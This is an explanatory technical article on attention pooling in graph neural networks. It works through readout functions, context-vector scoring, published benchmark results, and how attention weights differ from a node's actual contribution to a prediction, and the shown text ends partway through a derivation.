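# Attention pooling in graph neural networks: how learned weights combine node features and what those weights reveal

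## Graph layers, node features and the need to pool them

A graph neural network takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Social networks, citation records and molecules can all be represented as graphs. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) lists antibacterial discovery, traffic prediction and fake news detection among the practical uses of these networks.

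Many tasks call for one answer about the whole graph, such as whether a molecule will bind to a certain receptor. But the network produces a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every node, so it needs a step that combines them. One such step, attention pooling, takes a weighted average of the node vectors, using weights that a trained part of the network computes separately for each graph. Because every node gets a weight, the weights can look like an explanation of the prediction, with the largest ones marking the atoms that decided it.

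### A molecule as a graph

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has the formula CH₃–CH₂–OH. If we leave out the hydrogens, it is a graph whose three nodes are the atoms carbon, carbon and oxygen, in that order, and whose two edges are the bonds between them. Trained chemists can often infer a molecule's function from a drawing of its atoms and bonds, according to the primer *Graph Data Modeling* (2025), and a graph neural network has to learn to do something similar from examples.

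Each node starts with a vector of features. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) described each atom by its element, atomic number, number of attached hydrogens and a few chemical properties, such as whether it donates or accepts electrons. Edges can have features too, in this case the type of bond (single, double, triple or aromatic). The team's most accurate model also treated hydrogens as nodes, although this made training roughly ten times slower.

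For example, two features can distinguish carbon, written (1, 0), from oxygen, written (0, 1). Ethanol is then the three vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus a list of which atoms are bonded.

### One graph layer, step by step

A graph layer is one round in which every node updates its vector from its own vector and those of its neighbours. Gilmer and colleagues showed that at least eight earlier models follow the same scheme. For node i, the layer first computes a message from each neighbour j, using the two nodes' vectors hᵢ and hⱼ and the features bᵢⱼ of the edge between them. It adds these messages up. An update function then combines the total with the node's old vector:

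mᵢ = Σⱼ M(hᵢ, hⱼ, bᵢⱼ)

new hᵢ = U(hᵢ, mᵢ)

The message function M and the update function U usually contain trained parameters, which all nodes share. The simplest version has no trained parameters. The message is the neighbour's vector, and the update adds it to the node's own. In ethanol, the node vectors then change as follows.

| Atom | Features | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
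| End carbon | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Middle carbon | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (5, 2) |
| Oxygen | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |

The second number in each vector comes only from the oxygen. The end carbon is two bonds away from it, so after one layer its second number is still 0. By then the middle carbon has the oxygen's features, and the second layer passes them on to the end carbon. Each further layer extends the reach by one bond in the same way, so after k layers an atom's vector includes features from every atom within k bonds. After the last layer, the hidden vector hᵢ therefore describes a whole neighbourhood rather than atom i alone, which makes a weight placed on it harder to interpret.

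Graph layers also make the features depend on how the atoms are connected. Dimethyl ether has the same atoms as ethanol, but in the order carbon, oxygen, carbon. The initial features sum to (2, 1) for both molecules, but after one pass through the simple layer above, they sum to (5, 2) for ethanol and (4, 3) for dimethyl ether.

### The readout: sum, mean and max

The final part of the network, often a simple classifier, expects an input of fixed length. Placing the hidden vectors end to end would give an input whose length depends on the number of nodes. Ethanol would yield six numbers, and ethylene glycol (oxygen, carbon, carbon, oxygen) would yield eight. Graphs can vary in size far more than that. Across the nine datasets used in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018), the average number of nodes per graph ranged from 13 to more than 500.

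The other obstacle is node order. A computer has to store the nodes in some order, but the molecule has none, so the prediction should be the same whichever order is used. Ethanol's three non-hydrogen atoms can be listed in six ways, and ten atoms can be listed in more than three million.

The readout is the step that turns all the hidden vectors of a graph into one vector for the whole graph. It must accept any number of nodes and give the same result in any order. The standard choices are to take the sum, the mean or the maximum of each coordinate. Applied directly to the atom features of three small molecules, they give these results:

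| Molecule | Atoms | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methanol | C, O | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
| Ethanol | C, C, O | (2, 1) | (⅔, ⅓) | (1, 1) |
| Ethylene glycol | O, C, C, O | (2, 2) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |

The maximum depends only on which elements occur, so it is the same for all three molecules. The mean depends on their proportions, so it separates ethanol from the other two but is the same for methanol and ethylene glycol. Only the sum is different for each of the three. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that, if each vector is first suitably transformed, a sum can give a different result for every different collection of vectors, provided that the collections are of bounded size and the features come from a countable set. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) finds the same ranking for combining neighbours inside a graph layer, at least when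 a different network may be used for each graph size.

Inside the layers, the choice can matter a great deal. Xu and colleagues tested two collections of Reddit discussion graphs in which every node had the same features. Networks that summed over neighbours classified 92.4% and 57.5% of the graphs correctly. Networks that averaged got 50.0% and 20.0%, the same as guessing among two and five classes, because the mean of identical vectors is the same vector. For the readout, the team used a sum for molecules and proteins but a mean for the social networks, including Reddit, because these choices gave better test results, even though the sum is more expressive.

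*Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) shows that a readout can erase information about the graph that the node vectors still contain. A plain mean has the further drawback of weighting every atom equally, even when only a few matter. In a molecule of fifty atoms, each one gets a weight of 2%, whether or not it is relevant.

### Attention as a weighted sum

Attention replaces the equal shares with computed ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in a survey of attention in graph networks, break the general method into three operations: score the items, normalise the scores, and take a weighted sum. In attention pooling, a trained scoring function gives each node a raw score aᵢ, usually by comparing its hidden vector with a trained context vector c. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into attention weights:

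αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights of one graph sum to 1. The vector for the whole graph is Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ.

Suppose the raw scores in ethanol are 2 for the oxygen, 1 for the middle carbon and 0 for the end carbon. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Using the vectors after one graph layer, the weighted sum is about (1.33, 0.91), while the plain mean is about (1.67, 0.67). Attention has moved the result towards the oxygen's vector, (1, 1).

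A node's softmax weight depends on the scores of the other nodes in the graph. If the molecule had one more atom with a raw score of 2, the oxygen's weight would drop from 0.67 to 0.40 even though its own score had not changed. A weight of 0.4 can therefore be unremarkable in a graph of three nodes and very large in a graph of a hundred. When all raw scores are equal, attention pooling reduces to the mean. Like the mean, it gives methanol and ethylene glycol the same vector if the scoring function uses only the atom features, because doubling every atom halves each atom's weight.

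### Weights on edges and weights on nodes

The best-known use of attention in graph networks is not in the readout. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, put it inside the graph layer, where it weights the messages between neighbours. This is edge attention. Their model, the Graph Attention Network or GAT, computes a raw score for the message from node j to node i:

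aᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(u · [Whᵢ ‖ Whⱼ])

W is a trained matrix, u is a trained vector, and ‖ joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, here 0.2. A softmax over node i and its neighbours gives the weights αᵢⱼ. The node's new vector is the weighted sum of the vectors Whⱼ, passed through a nonlinear function.

Brody and Alon (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, pointed out that under this rule the receiving node has no influence on how its neighbours rank. The product with u splits into one term that depends only on the receiving node i and another that depends only on the neighbour j. The first term is the same for all neighbours of i, and LeakyReLU preserves order, so only the second term affects the ranking. Their revised version, GATv2, removes this limitation by changing the order of the operations,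 and it outperformed GAT on their benchmarks. Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, nevertheless kept the older rule for a model meant to be interpretable, reasoning that a single ranking of nodes is easier to understand.

Edge attention weights the messages each node receives, while attention pooling weights the nodes when they are combined in the readout. In ethanol, leaving out the hydrogens, a GAT layer with one attention head produces seven weights: two for the messages into the end carbon (one from itself), three for the middle carbon and two for the oxygen. The weights into each atom sum to 1. Attention pooling produces three weights, one per atom, which sum to 1 over the whole molecule. A large edge weight means that one node's vector counted for much in the update of another. It doesn't show how much either node counted in the readout, if the model has one. Veličković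 and colleagues tested GAT on labelling individual nodes, such as the documents in a citation network, which requires no pooling.

They also suggested that the learned weights might make the model easier to interpret, as researchers had found in machine translation. Researchers have the same hope for attention pooling, and experiments can test whether a large weight means that the node's input drove the prediction. In 2026, Magister and Liò still called the value of attention as an explanation contested.

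### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed to reach its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about text models, argues that confusing the two is dangerous. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used.

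An explanation can help users without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a text model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or answers that people have marked as correct. The same applies to molecules. A chemist might expect a prediction of ethanol's solubility to depend on its oxygen atom. If the network relied on the number of carbons instead, a faithful explanation would highlight the carbons and look wrong to the chemist.

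A common way to test faithfulness is erasure, which means removing the parts an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes, or removing the lowest-ranked parts and checking that it does not. For graphs, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) calls an explanation sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and necessary if changing the highlighted part alters the prediction. A faithful explanation is both. For example, if a classifier detects oxygen in ethylene glycol, an explanation that highlights one of the two oxygens is sufficient but not necessary, because the other oxygen supports the same prediction. Removing either atom alone would change nothing, so a tester might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

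Erasure also needs a baseline, because removing almost anything may affect a network's output. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) masks the 10% of nearby edges that a gradient-based method ranks highest and compares the effect with masking random edges. Masking the top-ranked edges had a clearly larger effect for only a few of the training methods it compares.

Plausibility is easier to measure when the right answer is known in advance. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) scores explanations by how well they rank the nodes of a known pattern above all others, where 1 is a perfect score and 0.5 is chance. Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, assigns each part of the input a number for how much it mattered. It scored 0.88 on one artificial dataset and 0.22 on another. The low score shows that the method missed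 the intended pattern, but not whether the network had used that pattern. Data that aren't artificial rarely come with a known correct explanation, and the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) names this as the main reason faithfulness is so hard to establish.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that probably no method can be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must fail on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

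## The learned context vector: from documents to word graphs

Attention pooling needs a rule that turns each hidden vector into a raw score. One influential rule comes from the Hierarchical Attention Network, a text classifier that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) presented in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*. The network predicts the star rating of a review or the topic of a question, and it scores each word by comparing it with a trained context vector. This comparison doesn't use word order, so it works just as well on the nodes of a graph.

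### How the layer computes its weights

The Hierarchical Attention Network first reads each sentence with a recurrent network, which processes the words one at a time and carries information from each word to the next. One pass runs forwards and another backwards. Together they give every word a hidden vector hᵢ that depends on the whole sentence, much as graph layers give every node a hidden vector that depends on its neighbourhood. The attention layer then computes each word's raw score in two steps:

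uᵢ = tanh(Whᵢ + b)

aᵢ = uᵢ · c

A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ becomes the sentence vector. The same procedure, with a separate W, b and c, combines the sentence vectors into a document vector, from which a classifier predicts the label.

The trained matrix W mixes the coordinates of the hidden vector into new ones, and the trained vector b shifts them. Then tanh squeezes each coordinate to between −1 and 1. The context vector c has one number per coordinate, which sets how strongly that coordinate raises or lowers the raw score. The vector uᵢ serves only to compute the score, and the final weighted sum uses the original hᵢ.

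W and b make a difference only because of the tanh. Without it, the raw score would be hᵢ · (Wᵀc) + b · c. The single vector Wᵀc could then replace W and c, and the softmax would cancel b · c because it is the same for every word.

Yang and colleagues gave c 100 coordinates in their experiments. It starts with random values, and training adjusts it together with the rest of the network to reduce the classification error. The only labels are the ratings or topics of whole documents, so nothing in the training data marks which words are informative.

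### A fixed query for the informative word

Yang and colleagues compare c to a fixed query, "what is the informative word". The term query comes from models that answer questions. The model in *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) receives a list of statements and a question. In one example, Sam walks into the kitchen, picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops the apple, and the question is where the apple is. The model turns the question into a vector u and each statement into a vector mᵢ, and computes the statements' weights as softmax(u · mᵢ). A different question about the same story gives a different u, which can change the weights.

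A document classifier receives no question, so the context vector takes the place of u. After training, it is the same for every document. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) describes it as a representation of the optimal word, on average. *Bidirectional Context-Aware Hierarchical Attention Network for Document Understanding* (Remy, Tixier and Vazirgiannis, 2019) calls it a "super-word" and says that words closer to it get more attention.

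This picture is helpful but inexact, because a dot product does not measure distance. If c is (2, 1), a word vector u = (1, 0.5) points in the same direction as c and scores 2.5. A vector u close to (1, 1) points in a slightly different direction but scores almost 3, the upper limit for this c.

The same context vector also has to work for all the classes. One dataset consists of Yahoo Answers questions on ten topics. In a question about why zebras have stripes, the trained model gave large weights to words such as "camouflage" and "predator", and in a computing question to "web" and "browsers". The context vector therefore has to give high scores to words typical of any of the ten topics. Only the classifier, applied afterwards, determines which topic the words indicate.

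*A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) loosens this restriction. It uses the same formula without b, but with several context vectors, each of which produces its own set of weights and its own weighted sum, because a long sentence can have several parts that matter, such as two clauses joined by "and".

### An example with three nodes

Suppose a graph has three nodes with hidden vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, let b be zero, and let c be (2, 1). The layer then computes the following.

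| Node | hᵢ | uᵢ = tanh(hᵢ) | Raw score aᵢ | exp(aᵢ) | Weight αᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0.964, 0) | 1.928 | 6.876 | 0.365 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.762) | 0.762 | 2.142 | 0.114 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0.762, 0.762) | 2.285 | 9.824 | 0.521 |

For node 3, for example, the raw score is 2 × 0.762 + 1 × 0.762, or 2.285 before rounding. The three exponentials add up to 18.842, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The pooled vector is

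0.365 × (2, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 1) + 0.521 × (1, 1) = (1.251, 0.635)

The plain mean would be (1, 0.667).

The tanh changes which node gets the largest weight. Node 1's first coordinate is twice node 3's, and c emphasizes that coordinate most. But tanh flattens large values, so raising the input from 1 to 2 increases the output only from 0.762 to 0.964. Without the tanh, the raw scores are 4, 1 and 3, and the weights become 0.705, 0.035 and 0.260, so node 1 gets more than twice the weight of node 3.

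The tanh also limits how uneven the weights can be. With this c, every raw score lies between −3 and 3, so no weight can be more than e⁶, or about 403, times as large as another. Without the tanh there is no such limit, and a node can get a larger score simply because its hidden vector is longer.

### Same raw score, different weight

After training, W, b and c are fixed, so the raw score depends only on the hidden vector. Two nodes with identical hidden vectors get the same raw score, even in different graphs. Their weights can still differ between graphs, because the softmax normalizes each score over the nodes in its own graph.

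Propanol, for example, is ethanol with one more carbon in its chain. After one graph layer, which adds the neighbours' vectors to the atom's own, the oxygen has the hidden vector (1, 1) in both molecules. With the W, b and c from the example above, the oxygen's raw score is 2.285 in both, but its weight is 0.31 in ethanol and 0.25 in propanol.

Within one molecule, atoms with identical hidden vectors always get equal weights. The two oxygens of ethylene glycol, for example, have the same surroundings, so the graph layers give them the same vector and attention pooling gives them the same weight.

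Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, start their analysis from this distinction. They treat the raw score as a measure of a word's importance across the whole collection of texts, and the weight as a measure of its importance relative to the other words in one text. The simple model they mainly study has no recurrent network before the attention layer, so the hidden vector is just the word's own trained vector. Every occurrence of "good" therefore has the same raw score, and its weight varies between texts only because the other words do.

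The recurrent network in the Hierarchical Attention Network gives "good" a different hidden vector in different sentences, so the word's raw score can vary too. But the model encodes each sentence separately, so the words in a sentence repeated word for word get the same weights each time. Remy and colleagues regard this as a weakness. They made up a restaurant review in which each of five sentences begins with "terrible value" and then mentions something else, such as the seafood or the missing salad. The Hierarchical Attention Network put most of its word-level attention on "terrible value" in every sentence, which left little for the other complaints.

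Their remedy adds a term computed from the document's other sentences to the input of the tanh, so the scores also depend on those sentences. The improvement was small. On Yelp reviews, the best version classified 67.02% of documents correctly, against 66.55% for their own run of the Hierarchical Attention Network. Versions that used only the preceding sentences scored slightly lower than the original on two of the three datasets.

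### Attention compared with averaging

If c is zero, every raw score is zero whatever W and b are, and the layer computes the mean. Comparing attention with averaging therefore shows how much a trained context vector adds. Yang and colleagues tested versions of their network that used the mean, the maximum or attention at both levels. The table gives the percentage of documents classified correctly by each version and by the best earlier model in their comparison.

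| Dataset | Best earlier model | Mean | Maximum | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp 2013 | 65.1 | 67.0 | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| Yelp 2014 | 67.1 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| Yelp 2015 | 67.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 71.0 |
| IMDB | 45.3 | 47.8 | 48.2 | 49.4 |
| Yahoo Answers | 71.2 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| Amazon | 59.6 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 63.6 |

Attention was best on all six datasets, beating the mean by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. The accuracies look low because the tasks are fine-grained. For instance, IMDB reviewers chose among ten ratings, and always guessing the most common one would be right only 17.9% of the time.

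Attention accounts for less than half of the improvement over earlier models. On Yelp 2013, the version with plain averaging beat the best earlier model by 1.9 points, and attention added another 1.2. On the other five datasets, the averaging version also gained more over the earlier model than attention added.

On both IMDB and Yelp 2014, the gain from attention is smaller than the difference between the original results and those of a later rerun. *DocBERT* (Adhikari, Ram and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 51.2% over five runs of the Hierarchical Attention Network on IMDB and 67.9% on Yelp 2014, compared with the original 49.4% and 70.5%. Chance variation between runs does not explain these differences, since the five runs differed by only a few tenths of a point. The data may be part of the reason, because the IMDB collection in the rerun had fewer than half as many reviews as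 the original.

A simpler network, with a single recurrent layer and careful regularisation (measures against overfitting), beat the rerun on both datasets, scoring 52.8% and 68.7%. The large pretrained language model BERT reached 55.6% and 72.5%. So the context vector improved one network, but other changes could improve accuracy by as much or more.

### The weights of "good" and "bad"

Yang and colleagues also examined whether a word's weight depends on its context. The word "good" can appear in a one-star review because the writer liked one part of the meal or wrote "not good". A model that gave "good" the same importance everywhere would handle such reviews badly.

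In the Yelp 2013 test reviews, the attention weights of "good" and "bad" each ranged from near 0 to near 1. The weights of "good" were mostly close to zero in one-star reviews and shifted upwards as the rating rose. The weights of "bad" were larger in poor reviews than in good ones.

The team concluded that the model captures how a word's importance depends on context. The plots show that the weights vary sensibly, but for two possible reasons. The recurrent network may give "good" a different hidden vector, and therefore a lower raw score, when "not" comes before it. Or the raw score may stay the same while a stronger word such as "terrible" receives most of the weight. Plots of the raw scores would have distinguished between these explanations.

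The pattern is also evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The weights match a reader's likely expectation that "good" would matter more in a favourable review, but the plots do not show whether the predicted rating depended on the word in proportion to its weight.

### Documents as graphs of words

Using the layer on a graph requires changing only the source of the hidden vectors. *Structural Attention Neural Networks for improved sentiment analysis* (2017) applied tanh and a shared context vector to the nodes of a syntax tree, which represents how the words of a sentence group grammatically. In *Message Passing Attention Networks for Document Understanding* (2019), Nikolentzos, Tixier and Vazirgiannis represented a whole document as a graph.

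Each distinct word is a node, and an edge runs from one word to another if the second directly follows the first somewhere in the text. The edge's weight is the number of times this happens. For example, "good food and good service" becomes a graph with four nodes and four edges: good → food, food → and, and → good, good → service. The Hierarchical Attention Network would give the two occurrences of "good" separate attention weights, but in the word graph they are one node with one attention weight.

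The graph also contains a document node, with edges to and from every word. In each graph layer, a node averages the vectors of the nodes with edges into it, weighted by the edge weights. In the example, "good" averages the vectors of "and" and the document node. A small neural network transforms this average, and a gated recurrent unit then combines the result with the node's previous vector. The unit's trained gates control how much old information to keep.

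The readout uses the Hierarchical Attention Network's formula without the bias term b. It applies tanh to each word's transformed hidden vector, takes the dot product with a context vector that is randomly initialized and then learned, and applies a softmax to get the weights. The document node's vector bypasses the attention layer, and the model concatenates it with the pooled vector. Nikolentzos and colleagues chose this design because they expected the document node to learn summary information about the text, such as its size and vocabulary.

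The document node makes the attention weights harder to interpret in two ways. Half of the readout's output comes from this node and has no attention weight, so a word can affect the prediction through it even if the word's own weight is close to zero. The node also mixes the words' vectors, because the first layer brings information from every word to the document node and the second layer sends it back to the words. A large weight on "good" therefore applies to a vector that may contain information from the entire document.

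The model repeats the readout after every graph layer and joins the results. With two layers and hidden vectors of 64 numbers, this gives 256 numbers for the document and two attention weights for every word. In early experiments with a readout only after the last layer, using two or more layers always lowered accuracy. The team suspected that by then the hidden vectors represented broad surroundings rather than particular words.

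### What the ablations measured

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a model to measure how much that part contributes. Nikolentzos and colleagues ran ablations on three datasets: Reuters news stories with eight topics, short film review snippets (Polarity) and full film reviews from IMDB. The last two have two classes, positive and negative, so the IMDB figures are not comparable with those for classification into ten ratings.

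| Version | Reuters | Polarity | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, two graph layers | 97.07 | 80.24 | 91.30 |
| One graph layer | 96.57 | 79.91 | 90.57 |
| Four graph layers | 97.48 | 80.52 | 91.30 |
| Edges without direction | 97.35 | 80.05 | 90.97 |
| No document node | 96.66 | 79.15 | 91.09 |
| Document node included in attention | 96.93 | 80.62 | 91.12 |
| Sum over neighbours instead of average | 96.02 | 79.84 | 91.16 |
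| Update from neighbours only | 97.12 | 79.22 | 89.50 |

Removing the document node lowered accuracy on all three datasets, by up to 1.1 points. Treating it as an ordinary node in the readout, instead of letting it bypass attention, had a smaller effect, with accuracy falling slightly on Reuters and IMDB but rising on Polarity.

Ignoring edge direction helped on Reuters and hurt on the two review datasets. The team's explanation is that topics depend mainly on which words occur, while sentiment also depends on their order, as in a negation. Averaging over neighbours worked better than summing on all three datasets, unlike in Xu and colleagues' tests on Reddit graphs. The nodes in those graphs had no distinguishing features, whereas the nodes of a word graph have them from the start. Nikolentzos and colleagues also suspect that word graphs have a similar structure whatever the text is about,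 so that the extra structural information in a sum helps little.

They also tried using several context vectors instead of one, but the results were not convincing, even with a penalty to make the vectors differ. Edge attention in the style of the Graph Attention Network was no better than averaging.

However, none of the ablations replaces the attention readout with a mean or a sum, so they do not show how much the context vector contributed. The comparison with other models doesn't show this either. The standard model was more accurate than the Hierarchical Attention Network on seven of ten datasets and less accurate on Reuters, Polarity and Yelp 2013. But both models pool with a trained context vector, so these differences must come from other parts of the design.

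### The plain form in newer graph networks

Graph networks still use this kind of readout. *Graph Neural Post-selection for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) uses it to pool nodes, which are the detectors in an error-correcting code, but its scoring function has ReLU in place of tanh. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the raw scores have no upper limit.

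*DTA-GT* (Zeng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler form. Its model predicts how accurate or how fast a neural network will be from a graph of the network's operations, which avoids training or timing every candidate. The attention weights are softmax(Hr), where the rows of H are the hidden vectors and r is a trained vector that serves as the context vector. The formula has no W, b or tanh. If r were (2, 1), the three nodes of the earlier example would have raw scores of 4, 1 and 3, so node 1 would get the largest weight.

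Unlike the word graph model, this one deliberately has no added summary node, because such a node would create new paths between operations and other parts of the model rely on the original paths. Zeng and colleagues compared attention pooling with a readout that uses a summary token. They measured how well the predicted ranking of the networks matched the true one, where 1 is perfect agreement. Attention pooling scored higher on all four tasks. On one benchmark, it scored 0.695 against 0.670 for accuracy and 0.865 against 0.842 for speed.

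This test compares two ways of summarising a graph but doesn't include a mean or a sum. Including one would be useful, because *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* finds that a plain sum or mean is hard to beat on many graph classification benchmarks, and that elaborate pooling brings only small, inconsistent gains. The clearest evidence here that a trained context vector improves on averaging therefore still comes from Yang and colleagues' experiments on text.

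## How a node's weight differs from its contribution to the prediction

The attention weights determine how much of each node's hidden vector goes into the pooled vector, but the prediction also depends on the classifier that follows. A node can have the largest weight in its graph and still add nothing to the output if the classifier scores its vector zero. Sun and Lu analysed this difference in a text classifier with a trained context vector. The algebra is the same for graphs, as long as a linear classifier follows the readout.

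### Class scores and contributions

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the pooled vector by a trained number and adds up the results. If w is the vector of these numbers, the output s is the dot product of w with the pooled vector. It splits into one term per node:

s = w · Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ = Σᵢ αᵢ(w · hᵢ) = Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ

The class score sᵢ = w · hᵢ is the output the classifier would give if the readout received node i alone, since a single node always gets a weight of 1. Sun and Lu call it the polarity score. With two classes, the sign of the score determines which class the node counts towards. The product αᵢsᵢ is the node's contribution, the part of the output that comes directly from node i.

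Let w be (1, −1) in the earlier example with three nodes.

| Node | hᵢ | Weight αᵢ | Class score sᵢ | Contribution αᵢsᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.365 | 2 | 0.730 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.114 | −1 | −0.114 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.521 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.616, which is also the dot product of w with the pooled vector (1.251, 0.635). Node 3 has more than half the weight, but its two coordinates cancel in the class score, so it contributes nothing. Node 1 contributes more than the total, and node 2 subtracts a little.

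Many classifiers also add a trained constant k to the output. Because the weights sum to 1, this is the same as adding k to every class score. If k is 1, node 3's contribution is 0 when k is kept separate and 0.521 when the class scores include it, although the network is the same. A contribution therefore depends partly on whether the class scores include k. This choice does not affect the two quantities below, because they depend only on the difference between a node's class score and the output.

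### Raising a raw score and removing a node

Raising one node's raw score increases its weight and shrinks all the others. For the softmax, the derivative of αᵢ with respect to aᵢ is αᵢ(1 − αᵢ), and the derivative of any other weight αⱼ is −αᵢαⱼ. Multiplying each by its class score and adding up gives

∂s/∂aᵢ = αᵢsᵢ − αᵢ Σⱼ αⱼsⱼ = αᵢ(sᵢ − s)

The output s is the weighted average of the nodes' class scores, so giving a node more weight raises s only if that node's score is above s. Even if a node's class score is positive, giving the node more weight lowers s when the score is below s.

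Suppose instead that node i disappears from the pooling step while all other hidden vectors stay the same. The softmax then divides each remaining weight by 1 − αᵢ, so the new output is (s − αᵢsᵢ)/(1 − αᵢ). Subtracting the old output gives the removal effect:

(s − αᵢsᵢ)/(1 − αᵢ) − s = αᵢ(s − sᵢ)/(1 − αᵢ)

This is the derivative with its sign reversed, divided by 1 − αᵢ. In the example, the values are as follows.

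| Node | Contribution | ∂s/∂aᵢ | Removal effect | Output without the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.505 | −0.795 | −0.179 |
| 2 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.207 | 0.823 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.321 | 0.671 | 1.287 |

Removing node 3 more than doubles the output, from 0.616 to 1.287, even though the node contributed nothing. Its weight of 0.521 had reduced the weights of the other two nodes. Without it, node 1's weight rises from 0.365 to 0.762 and node 2's from 0.114 to 0.238. Removing node 1 changes the output slightly more and also changes the predicted class.

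Replacing node 3's vector with zeros in the weighted sum, while keeping its weight, would not have changed the prediction, because this subtracts only the node's contribution, which was zero. Experiments that erase heavily weighted words can therefore give different results depending on whether they rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1.

Small weights are more informative than large ones about a node's contribution. When αᵢ is close to zero, all three quantities are also close to zero, unless the class score is extreme. A large weight allows a large effect, but the class score determines its size and direction.

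### Evidence for and against a class

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a text classifier with one attention layer and a linear final layer. They calculated exactly how its output responds to a small change in a word's vector. For a single set of weights with raw scores aᵢ = hᵢ · c, their result reduces to

∂s/∂hᵢ = αᵢw + αᵢ(sᵢ − s)c

The w term is the effect of changing what the vector adds to the weighted sum, and the c term is the effect of changing the node's weight. Both are proportional to αᵢ. Lopardo and colleagues say this may partly explain why attention weights correlate with gradient-based attributions, but they warn that the correlation may not hold in deeper networks.

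They also analysed LIME, an attribution method that replaces random words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the original model's outputs. If the final layer gives a word's vector a score of zero, the word's attention weight drops out of their formula for LIME, however large it is. This result matches node 3's contribution but not its removal effect. Replacing a word differs from deleting it because the placeholder has its own vector and takes a share of the attention.

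An attention weight also has no sign, so it can't show whether an input counts for or against a prediction. In one review used to compare explanation methods, every method marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and a method that multiplies gradients by inputs marked it as counting against a positive rating. The attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word, whether averaged over the model's attention heads or taken at their maximum.

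In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of attention weights' lack of a sign, using collections of images rather than graphs. The network pools the images in each collection with attention and predicts one label for the collection. In one test, the images are handwritten digits and the label depends on whether the collection contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. This rule determines which images support the label and which count against it.

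For a standard attention network, the team compared two ways of finding evidence for and against a class. The first treated high attention weights as evidence for the class and low weights as evidence against it. The second ran each image through the network by itself, which for a linear classifier gives the image's class score. The team scored both methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect.

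| Ranking of the images | Supporting evidence | Average over supporting and opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| Attention weights | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Output for each image alone | 87.9 | 87.7 |

The attention weights were almost as good as the single-image outputs at identifying supporting images. They were much worse when the ranking also had to identify opposing evidence, because a low weight can mean that an image is irrelevant rather than evidence against the label.

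Chraki and colleagues also removed the most heavily weighted parts of medical images first and found that the standard network's confidence did not fall steadily. This may be because, under the removal formula, removing a part with a large weight raises the output whenever that part's class score is below the current average.

### Classifiers that are not linear

Splitting the prediction into node contributions requires a linear classifier. If the classifier instead multiplies the two coordinates of the pooled vector, the output for the three-node example is 1.251 × 0.635, or about 0.79. Alone, the nodes would give 0, 0 and 1, and their weighted average is 0.52. The remaining 0.27 comes from combining nodes and cannot be assigned to any single node. Without node 3, nodes 1 and 2 together give about 0.36, although each would give 0 alone.

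A local version of the derivative survives. If f is the classifier and z the pooled vector, then

∂f/∂aᵢ = αᵢ ∇f(z) · (hᵢ − z)

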